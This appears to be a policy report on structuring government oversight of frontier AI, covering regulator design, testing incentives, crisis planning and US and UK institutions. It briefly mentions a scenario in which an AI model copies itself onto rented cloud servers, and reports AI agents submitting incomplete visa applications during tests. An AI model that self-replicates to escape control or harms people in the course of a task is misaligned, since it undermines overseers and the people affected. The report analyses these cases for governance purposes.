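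Using two testers to catch more dangers can also delay more safe models. Suppose each tester wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and either can hold up a release. If their errors are independent, they will delay 19% of safe models. Requiring both to agree before a delay cuts false alarms to 1%, but a dangerous model is then released whenever either tester misses the danger, which happens 36% of the time. So a government with two testers still needs to decide what happens when they disagree, and somebody other than the testers should make that decision.

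### Promoting and policing: the Atomic Energy Commission

The best-known case for separating the promotion of an industry from its regulation is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The same five commissioners were responsible for both the industry's growth and the safety conditions in its licences. They gave the regulatory staff a separate director in 1961, but he still reported to them.

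The conflict became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks, a backup system has to get water to the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, the emergency water did not reach the model core as engineers had expected. The AEC issued interim rules in 1971 and in January 1972 opened public hearings on them that lasted well over a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, questioned the AEC's experts at the hearings, and some of those experts turned out to have serious doubts about the calculations behind the rules. Also in 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was not properly applying a new environmental law to its licences.

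The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed in October 1974, abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and split its work between two new bodies from January 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, development and weapons work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection. Safety was one motive for the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, the White House also wanted an agency that could concentrate on developing new sources of energy.

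The split removed the formal conflict, but the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its habits. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at a plant in Ohio, and neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that other operators learned from it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. It also recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. The commission thus wanted a regulator that was independent of the industry's promoters and led by one accountable person. President Carter kept the five commissioners but strengthened the chairman's powers in 1980.

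It is hard to say how much safer the split made reactors, because the accident at Three Mile Island led to new rules and training only four years after the NRC opened. Separation may also make a regulator too cautious, since it is blamed for accidents but not for power stations that are never built. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

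AI programmes often combine the two jobs again. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has to report on both AI's risks and its opportunities. In Britain, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Somebody in government has to weigh the benefits against the risks, and elected leaders are the natural choice. The lesson of the AEC applies more strongly to the officials who tell those leaders how large the risks are.

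### One point of failure

If a single lead is wrong, slow or short of staff, nobody else has the power to act. For example, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress in 2026 would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a dangerous model, by asking a federal judge in Washington. The bill would bar all other federal agencies from suspending one. Companies would know whom they had to deal with, and the judge could refuse a mistaken request. But if the department, which also has a mission to promote American business, wrongly decided not to go to court, no other agency could.

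Political capture is a related danger. If one person runs the whole programme, a president who wants fewer restrictions needs to replace or persuade only that person. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports Trump's view that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. Having several agencies gives limited protection against a president with this view, because he appoints most of their heads and their failures therefore share a cause (see the table above). Courts, state governments and foreign testing institutes are more independent of him, though they may have less access to the models.

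### When more bodies make things worse

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), on guards at nuclear sites, describes three ways in which backups can reduce safety. Extra parts make a system more complex and can introduce new failures, for example when an additional guard is working for the thieves. People also neglect a duty when they think somebody else will do it. And people who feel safer because there are backups may take greater risks.

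All three could happen in AI testing. Each agency that holds a dangerous model, or a detailed account of how it attacks a water utility, is another possible source of a leak. If each agency has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among five agencies is nearly 5%. A tester with a tight deadline may skip a difficult test that it expects another agency to run, and a company may release a model sooner because two agencies have looked at it.

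Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) attributes neglect to incentives. In its game-theoretic model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how much effort to make. Redundancy can help when the agencies' preferences differ from the principal's. It helps less when even one agency's preferences are close to the principal's, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

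Two testers who each rely on the other can do worse than one attentive tester, but only if both become much less careful. If a quarter of misses share a cause, each tester's miss rate would have to rise from 20% to about 41% before the pair did worse. If half share a cause, the threshold is about 34%. Moderate free-riding therefore wastes money without making the public less safe, but two agencies that each do half the job could miss more than one attentive tester would. Governments can reduce the temptation to free-ride by requiring each tester to record what it tested before it sees the other's results.

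Having several bodies can also make it harder to know whom to blame. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces this worry to a dispute in the early 1940s, in which Herman Finer argued that democratic responsibility depends on clear lines of command. Finer's view is compatible with several bodies running the same tests if one minister answers for the decision that follows, but it is harder to reconcile with several bodies making that decision.

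### Britain relies on its existing regulators

Britain has tried the version of this approach that relies on each body's knowledge of its field. Before 2023, a review covered in ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* had already concluded that the country didn't need a new AI regulator, but that every existing regulator had to adapt.

The government's white paper of March 2023 set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, without a new law, while a small central government function would monitor risks and look for gaps. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* recalls that ministers' reasons were flexibility, agility and encouraging innovation, and that its authors worried at the time that issues would fall between regulators. Later in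 2023 the government founded what is now UK AISI, which tests frontier models but has no power to compel companies.

In 2024 the main regulators told a parliamentary committee that they were "well-placed" to deal with AI in their sectors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The committee welcomed a government review of whether they needed new powers, and wanted ministers to report to Parliament quarterly on how well the approach was working. Labour won the election that July after promising rules for the most powerful models, but the bill was delayed. A witness later complained to the UK Parliament that ministers had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

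At least 13 regulators had responsibilities for AI by February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. That is well above the six to eight members that Provan and Kenis think can govern themselves as equals. The regulators asked for more money and closer cooperation, and preferred a coordinating body to a "super-regulator". They have an interest in keeping their own powers, but their preference also fits Provan and Kenis's recommendation of a separate office for a large network.

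Politicians disagreed about the remedy. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, wrote in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) that the country could no longer accept a voluntary approach that covered only some domains. Lord Harper (2026), also a Conservative, opposed a single regulator in a June debate. He wanted existing regulators to balance AI principles against their duties on growth and innovation. Those duties recreate a mild form of the AEC's problem, because they require the same regulator to protect people from a product and to help the businesses that sell it.

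On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, gives two main reasons. The first is that British law applies to AI mostly when somebody puts it to use, so the burden falls on users rather than designers. The second is that regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks. The committee wanted the regulator to receive complaints, monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. It also wanted some high-risk systems to need prior approval.

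The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was less pessimistic. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Both views could be right, because a regulator may have enough power within its own field even if nobody has power over the model that all the fields use.

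In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a different division of work. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new statutory regulator to enforce the limits. This would make one party responsible for each decision and separate the people who measure risk from those who penalise companies.

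The government has moved only part of the way. In October it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Its reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments. By 2 December, ministers wanted international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

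British experience is evidence against relying on sector regulators alone for frontier models, but it offers little evidence on redundancy. Each of the 13 regulators covered AI in its own field, and none had the power to test a model before its release or check another regulator's test. The committees have not shown that Britain suffered more harm from AI than it would have with a single regulator. Their evidence concerns regulators' lack of powers and money, and a single regulator that lacked these would have the same trouble.

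## The case for discretion over fixed plans and targets

Whether there is one regulator or thirteen, each must choose between holding its staff to detailed targets and trusting their judgement. The case for trust is that AI changes fast and the most important work is hard to measure. A tester who notices something odd in Halden's model on day nine should follow it up, even if the schedule reserves that day for the next test. Some research agencies already give programme directors this freedom, and economists have compared autonomy with targets in ordinary government offices.

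The argument about measurement comes from the economics of pay. The argument about change comes mostly from military and flood planning.

### What happens when only some work counts

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. They illustrated the problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

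In earlier models the worker had a single task, so a larger reward led to more effort. In the multitask model the worker also decides how to divide attention between tasks. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. In the version most relevant here, time on either task is equally tiring, and the worker will put in some hours for the fixed wage alone. With no bonus, the worker has no financial reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Once one task earns even a small bonus, the worker loses money by spending time on the other, and so shifts hours to the task with the bonus.

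Suppose an agency's testing team has 100 hours. Each evaluation takes five hours and finds one dangerous flaw. Getting the developer to fix it takes another five hours of calls, explanations and retesting. The agency counts evaluations but has no reliable way to measure the follow-up.

| How the agency treats the team | Hours on evaluations | Hours on follow-up | Flaws found | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
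| Fixed salary, with a request to split the time evenly | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed salary, with a target of 16 evaluations | 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Bonus for each evaluation | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The bonus doubles the number in the annual report, but nobody repairs anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. If the unmeasured task is so important that the job is worth nothing without it, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that take time away from it.

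Real testers would probably move fewer hours than this, since many of them took the job out of concern for safety. The effect also weakens if one task makes the other easier. For example, if running evaluations teaches the team what developers need to know, a modest bonus for evaluations could do some good.

In the model, the employer can also keep some of the targets by putting the measurable work in one job and the unmeasurable work in another, then rewarding the first and paying a plain salary for the second. Two people with 50 hours each would then get back to ten repairs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that each task should belong to one person, which fits GAO's wish for clear owners. But dividing the jobs is a disadvantage when both need the same knowledge. For example, the tester who broke into the water utilities' control software is probably the best person to show Halden how it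 happened.

### Planning without a single forecast

Even perfect measurement wouldn't help much if the plan measured the wrong things. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. AI seems to fit this definition. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies cannot base their policy on one forecast of AI progress to 2030, and should instead revise that policy repeatedly.

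One response is to choose an option that works tolerably in many futures over one that works best in the most likely future. Suppose a government can fund only one team, either cyber specialists or general crisis staff. On an invented scale of 0 to 10, the specialists score 9 if the next AI crisis is a cyberattack and 2 if it is anything else, while the general team scores 6 either way. To maximise the expected score, the government should choose the specialists if the chance of a cyberattack is above 4/7, or about 57%. If officials' estimates of that chance range from 30% to 80%, they may never agree on a forecast. They can still agree that the general team avoids the worst result, although it would score three points lower than the specialists in a cyberattack.

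Planners also decide in advance what would make them change course. They choose *signposts*, which are conditions to monitor, and *trigger points*, which are the values of those conditions at which somebody must act. A trigger point has to come early enough to leave time for the action.

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, combines regular reviews with discretion over which works to build and when. The plan assumes that the sea will rise 90 cm by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of 2.7 m, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a review by the Environment Agency, the public body that manages England's flood defences. The plan's decision-making framework, which the agency describes in its 2021 monitoring review, lets planners switch between several possible sequences of works. The agency checks the plan's ten indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. *Taking an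 adaptive approach*, the agency's guide to the process, says that the timing of each phase may change.

The first full review, in 2023, moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, because whatever option the agency chooses has to be working by 2070. The reviews have continued, and the agency added a summary of the 15-year review to the plan's web page in August 2026. Even with flexible timing, the plan needed clear roles. The agency's partners complained that responsibilities were unclear, and the 2023 update had to spell out who would deliver what.

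*Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) analysed 238 papers on this style of planning and found that it was spreading from theory into practice, but that long-term planning and funding remained a problem. The researchers judged how far it had improved decisions mostly from their own experience and published planning documents, and some of them had helped to invent the method. Their review is decent evidence that planners find the approach useful, but it can't show that places using it suffer less flood damage.

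### How quickly AI plans go out of date

A ten-year review cycle would be far too slow for frontier AI. According to Anthropic, version 2.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in October 2024. It set thresholds for dangerous abilities, with stronger safeguards to follow when a model reached them. By May 2025, seven months later, the company could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the stronger safeguards.

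Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026, with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for the company. On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it was updating the roadmap because it had already achieved two of the goals. Goals met within 37 days may have been nearly finished when Anthropic wrote them down, so this update is weaker evidence of rapid change than the threshold. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

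Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to stop if going ahead would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the company's main reason was that less careful rivals would take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and they did not. Rivals already existed in 2023, so it is hard to tell how much of the change responded to new facts and how much to the promise becoming harder to keep.

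Another of the company's reasons is close to the multitask model. Declaring that an AI model had reached a threshold would oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare it, and the people reading the evidence had a reason to play down the danger.

### A capability plan for AI crises

If thresholds and forecasts go out of date this quickly, a government might do better to plan around what it needs to be able to do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for this. It cites Britain's national risk register, which ranked pandemic influenza as the top risk from 2008 to 2020. The country's preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

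Nobody can say how likely an unreleased frontier model is to copy itself onto rented cloud computers. But officials can work out today who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal power would let the agency order a shutdown.

The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Each class has three either-or questions, so there are eight combinations of answers to fill with scenarios. For cyber threats, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have the dangerous ability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Mengesha and colleagues want varied scenarios because 12 of the 15 behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. Where several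 scenarios fit one combination, they choose the most severe, so the library leans towards extreme events.

Each of the 65 capabilities pairs an action with a target, so "contain" plus "deployment" means cutting off a model that people are already using. For every capability in every scenario, a rater decides whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

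Finally, the government picks a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. The pilot compares five.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | it helps at least partly and the response fails without it |
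| Worst case | it helps at least partly, has no substitute, and the scenario threatens human existence |

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the research team made all the ratings, with at most two for each judgment. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the pattern holds in a fuller study, a government could start building capabilities before it agrees on which risks concern it most.

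The small sample is one reason to be cautious about that conclusion, and the similarity of the rules is another. Four of the five accept any capability that helps at least partly, so they were always likely to produce similar rankings. The fifth, which sets a higher bar for effectiveness, produced a different order.

The ratings of what governments could improvise may be more useful. In cyber and biological crises, governments could draw on existing institutions to some extent. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 36% for cyber threats and 62% for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which had a substitute, so a government with 11 of them might still fail.

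Mengesha and colleagues did not compare their ranking with performance in an exercise or a past crisis. Their raters assumed a generically competent government and did not check what any actual government can do. The method does not specify what should trigger investment in a capability or how to divide a budget. The full table would need 65 × 28 = 1,820 sets of ratings from each complete pass through the scenarios, and the team says it stopped at 13 capabilities because it lacked the person-hours.

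This only partly supports the case for discretion. The method avoids forecasts and fixed task lists, but it is still a systematic plan, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis. They also want governments to revise the scenarios at agreed signposts, because the American scenarios kept shaping official lists long after the threats had changed.

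### Hidden failure, scarce staff and outside checks

Critics of discretion worry first that staff will be idle or timid. In the multitask model, the fixed salary works because the team is willing to work 100 hours without a bonus and to split them as its manager asks. Suppose instead that the team dislikes awkward conversations and spends the follow-up hours on friendly meetings that change nothing. The agency sees the same ten evaluations and ten flaws, but no repairs. A commitment to get each flaw repaired by a set date would have exposed this problem, though a target would not have prevented it.

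Defenders of discretion can reply that an agency can assess its testers' judgment without turning it into a number. Testers could write down why they pursued one lead and dropped another, and an experienced outsider could read a sample every few months. This would take time, and reviewers may be too kind to colleagues in a small field. Still, it would reveal more about the quality of the work than a count of evaluations does.

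Discretion also requires people whose judgment can be trusted, and there are not many of them. A mediocre tester may well do better with a good checklist than without one. If a programme relies on the judgment of three people and one leaves for a company that pays much more, the programme loses a third of that judgment. Fixed plans also need skilled people to write them and notice when they are wrong, but a plan lets a few experts guide many less experienced staff. This objection seems hard to answer for large programmes, but it has less force for a small testing team that can choose its members carefully.

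Outsiders have the most serious complaint, because they often can't see the reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had replaced specific commitments with aspirations. In a follow-up post, he argued that the policy ultimately depends on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He expected the company mostly to do what it believed was right, but saw little in the document that would bind it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote about it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A critic commenting on that post recalled that Anthropic employees had told him the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

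Anthropic's answer is disclosure and review. Version 3.0 provides for regular risk reports and external reviewers. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Readers may learn more from a frank risk report than from a threshold that the company had reasons not to declare. But while they can learn from the report what the company thinks of the danger, they have no promise to compare with what it does next.

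### Fixed tasks and fixed decision rules

People disagree about plans partly because they use the word to mean different things. A plan can set tasks, such as running 20 cyber evaluations by June, or it can set a decision rule. Such a rule might say that if two testers using different methods find that a model can break into utilities' software unaided, CISA warns the utilities within two days and one named official decides whether to ask for a delay. Testers can still investigate whatever they like, but officials must follow the rule when acting on what the testers find.

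Mengesha's *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues for agreeing such rules in advance. It finds that company safety policies are strong at controlling a single firm's releases but weak at responding to events outside the firm. Mengesha warns that without shared triggers and responses settled beforehand, a crisis will bring either paralysis or improvisation. The literature on deep uncertainty therefore gives little support to officials who would rather decide everything during the crisis itself.

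When a plan consists mainly of decision rules, much of the dispute over tasks and dates goes away. GAO already asks agencies to revisit their goals and update their agreements. The Thames plan has named roles and firm deadlines, yet its managers have moved those deadlines by as much as 15 years without abandoning it. People who want a comprehensive written plan and people who want room for judgment could both accept such a plan.

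They would still disagree about who should check the signposts. The Environment Agency cannot change the sea level to avoid paying for a higher defence, but an AI company that tests its own model, and must pay for safeguards if the result is bad, has a lot of influence over that result. Anthropic's old policy was a set of decision rules, and it ran into trouble because the company judged whether a threshold had been reached, bore the cost if it had, and could rewrite the rule.

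A government could reduce these problems by having a separate body decide whether the trigger has been met, and by applying rule changes only to models whose testing has not begun. Halden could then argue for a better rule next year but would still have to follow this year's. Decision rules do little for the patient, unmeasured follow-up in the testing team's example, because no trigger makes anyone do it well. They also can't cover events that nobody imagined, so officials will have to use their judgment when one happens.

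## Whether a single lead changes what agencies do

Since 2021 the US government has tried several kinds of AI lead, so its record is a rough test of GAO's advice that someone should be accountable for joint work. Congress created a small coordinating office, President Biden set up a council of department heads, and President Trump appointed an adviser and later put his intelligence chief in charge of a task force. These leads differed in rank, staff and closeness to the president, but none of them could reallocate another agency's funds.

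### An office with borrowed staff

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, to set up a National AI Initiative Office and appoint its director. The White House opened the office in January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term. Lynne Parker, the deputy US chief technology officer, became its founding director, and a panel of senior officials called the Select Committee on AI oversaw it, according to ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021).

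The office had little authority and relied on the goodwill of the agencies it was supposed to coordinate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI duties, describes it as a point of contact that shares technology and good practice between agencies and gives administrative support to the Select Committee. Its staff included people on loan from other agencies. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 15, §9412*, OSTP and the participating agencies estimate each year how much money the office needs and tell Congress what each agency has agreed to contribute.

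IAPP's *US National AI Office director steps down, discusses AI policy future* (2022) reported that Parker resigned in August 2022 after about 19 months. In December 2023, GAO found that OSTP had not told agencies which of them had to meet certain AI requirements. Of the 23 agencies GAO audited, ten had met all the requirements that applied to them, such as listing their uses of AI. Twelve had met only some, and one was exempt. A stronger office might have pressed the twelve to comply. But ten agencies complied without one, so the difference probably lay partly in the agencies' own staff or their managers' interest in AI.

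A statute can evidently keep an office in existence without making it important. GAO still listed the office in 2025, and the president's duties under the Act run until January 2031.

### A council, then an adviser

Biden gave the job to more senior people. His *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safe and trustworthy AI, created a White House AI Council of more than two dozen department heads and senior officials, chaired by Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy. Reed could ask a cabinet secretary why a task was late and go to the president if the answer was poor. But he also had to handle the rest of domestic policy, and the departments kept control of their own budgets.

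The order set more than 100 requirements for agencies, and the White House reported that agencies were meeting the early deadlines. Because the council began alongside a detailed plan with dated tasks, nobody can tell how much of that progress came from Reed's chairmanship and how much from the plan. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the council, which had no basis in statute, ended with it, less than 15 months after it began.

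Some of the structure beneath it survived. Trump's budget office still requires agencies to have a chief AI officer, and it had until July 2025 to convene a council of them, according to GAO. These officers resemble the agency leads that Horvitz and colleagues proposed in 2021, except that their council deals with AI outside national security systems.

Trump at first relied on one person, David Sacks, a technology investor who became his special adviser for AI and crypto. Sacks was a "special government employee", a status limited to 130 days of government work a year. *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), a White House order issued in January, also made the holder of Sacks's post co-chair of that council, which brings in outside experts. MeriTalk, a news site about federal technology, named the other co-chair as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

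Sacks had influence with the president but ran no agency. Another order that January gave him, Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to write an AI action plan, and the White House published it in July, roughly on time. Parker had returned to OSTP to work under Kratsios, and she left again after the plan came out, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. A few people close to a president can clearly write a plan quickly. But the plan consisted of recommended actions for agencies, so Sacks still had to persuade the agencies to carry them out.

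### Ten groups and 94 requirements

By the time the action plan appeared, GAO had counted 94 AI requirements that applied to or affected the whole government. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. The budget office was responsible for 15 of them, OSTP for nine and the president's executive office for one. The other 69 were the responsibility of the Commerce Department, two smaller agencies or federal agencies in general. GAO also found ten groups with a role in overseeing or advising on this work.

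| Group | Set up | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | 1976 | Advises the president and coordinates research |
| National Science and Technology Council | 1993 | Brings cabinet secretaries and agency heads together on science policy |
| Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI | 2016 | Spreads good practice and does the Select Committee's detailed work |
| Select Committee on AI | 2018 | Advises on research priorities |
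| Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise | 2018 | Coordinates federal research more widely |
| AI research working group | 2018 | Coordinates AI research across 32 participating agencies |
| AI Center of Excellence | 2019 | Advises agencies on buying and using AI |
| National AI Initiative Office | 2021 | Acts as a point of contact |
| National AI Advisory Committee | 2022 | Gives outside advice on the national initiative |
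| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | 2025, in its current form | Gives outside advice on science and technology |

Keeping ten groups in direct contact with one another takes 45 relationships, one for each pair. A lead who deals with each group directly needs ten. This is the simplest argument for having a lead, although a busy lead can also hold up work across all the groups.

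Seven of the ten groups are OSTP itself or bodies beneath it, so the director of OSTP has formally led most of this network for years. The groups mostly advise, coordinate and share information, and none of the responsibilities GAO lists is a power to order another agency to act or to move its money. The offices with the strongest tools for AI safety, such as the NSA, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, are not among the ten, so a lead for safety would have to coordinate more bodies than GAO counted.

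The number of bodies has also grown. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026, with the deputy secretary of defence and the armed services' seconds-in-command among its members (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*). The Gold Eagle clearinghouse and two task forces followed later that year.

Neither Biden's council nor Sacks got agencies to act quickly on the recommendations in GAO's earlier audit. The audit made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in December 2023. By July 2025 three agencies had carried out a total of four, and the other 16 had carried out none. The council existed for 13 of those months, and Sacks was in post as adviser for most of the rest. The change of president interrupted some of the work, because the new administration replaced the guidance that agencies were supposed to follow.

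### Order 14409 divides the lead

Order 14409, the cybersecurity order of June 2026, names no overall lead. It assigns six of its seven tasks with deadlines to different bodies, and the seventh to three agencies jointly.

The obvious candidate to lead was the National Cyber Director, a White House official whose job is to coordinate national cyber policy. The order's text in the Federal Register mentions him in five provisions, each of which requires other officials to consult him or coordinate with him but gives him no task of his own. If the Treasury and the NSA disagree about the clearinghouse, he can offer an opinion, but the order doesn't let him settle the dispute.

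Agencies cooperated under this arrangement. Gold Eagle launched publicly within two weeks of its deadline, and the White House (2026) said the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon had worked with companies to build it. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, after AI companies found weaknesses in some systems now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the three offices assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded they posed no immediate and widespread threat. That assessment was joint work, but the statement set no timetable for upgrading the systems and didn't identify which ones were affected.

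### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order adopting "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarised press reports of the force's charter, since the White House had released little detail. Clayton chairs the force, and the other three named leaders are vice chairs. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members. Sacks, now the "former AI czar", and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside.

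According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days it has to report to Trump. That makes the report due on 12 February 2027. It should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The Force had not published it as of 4 December 2026.

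CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported how the leaders divided the work:

| Who leads | Subject |
|---|---|
| Clayton, with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director | Putting the White House accord, a voluntary pledge by AI companies, into practice |
| Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief | How companies warn the government about breaches, and how it responds |
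| Scott Kupor, head of the personnel office | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| Sacks | A study of AI risks |

This puts someone in charge of each subject, as GAO recommends, but not always the obvious choice. Protecting critical infrastructure is CISA's job, but the official in charge of that committee runs federal hiring. Clayton's main job is overseeing the intelligence agencies, and he now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

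The Force asked the president's council of science advisers to write the risk study, which will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and control of AI models. Sacks co-chairs the council, and its members include the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia and a co-founder of Google, according to PC Gamer's *Trump appoints Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg*. These members know the industry very well, but their companies signed the accord that Clayton's group oversees, so the council has something like the Atomic Energy Commission's old conflict of interest.

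Clayton has put pressure on companies. During tests between May and August, AI agents built by Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and stop it happening again (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The Force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

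The Force has no power to punish anyone. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against wrongdoing. He has said the Force is considering mandatory incident reports, but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. For now, a company that ignored him could face action only under those agencies' existing powers.

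The Force's clearest result so far is that six companies that signed the accord now have deadlines for some of their promises. When members of the Force met them on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines if the companies announce what they have done. There is much less public evidence that the Force has changed what any federal agency does. It has set up committees and asked for a study, but an agency could take part in both without changing its own work.

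Some Democrats doubt that the arrangement will last. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. The end of Biden's council is a good reason to take that objection seriously.

### The Justice Department organises itself

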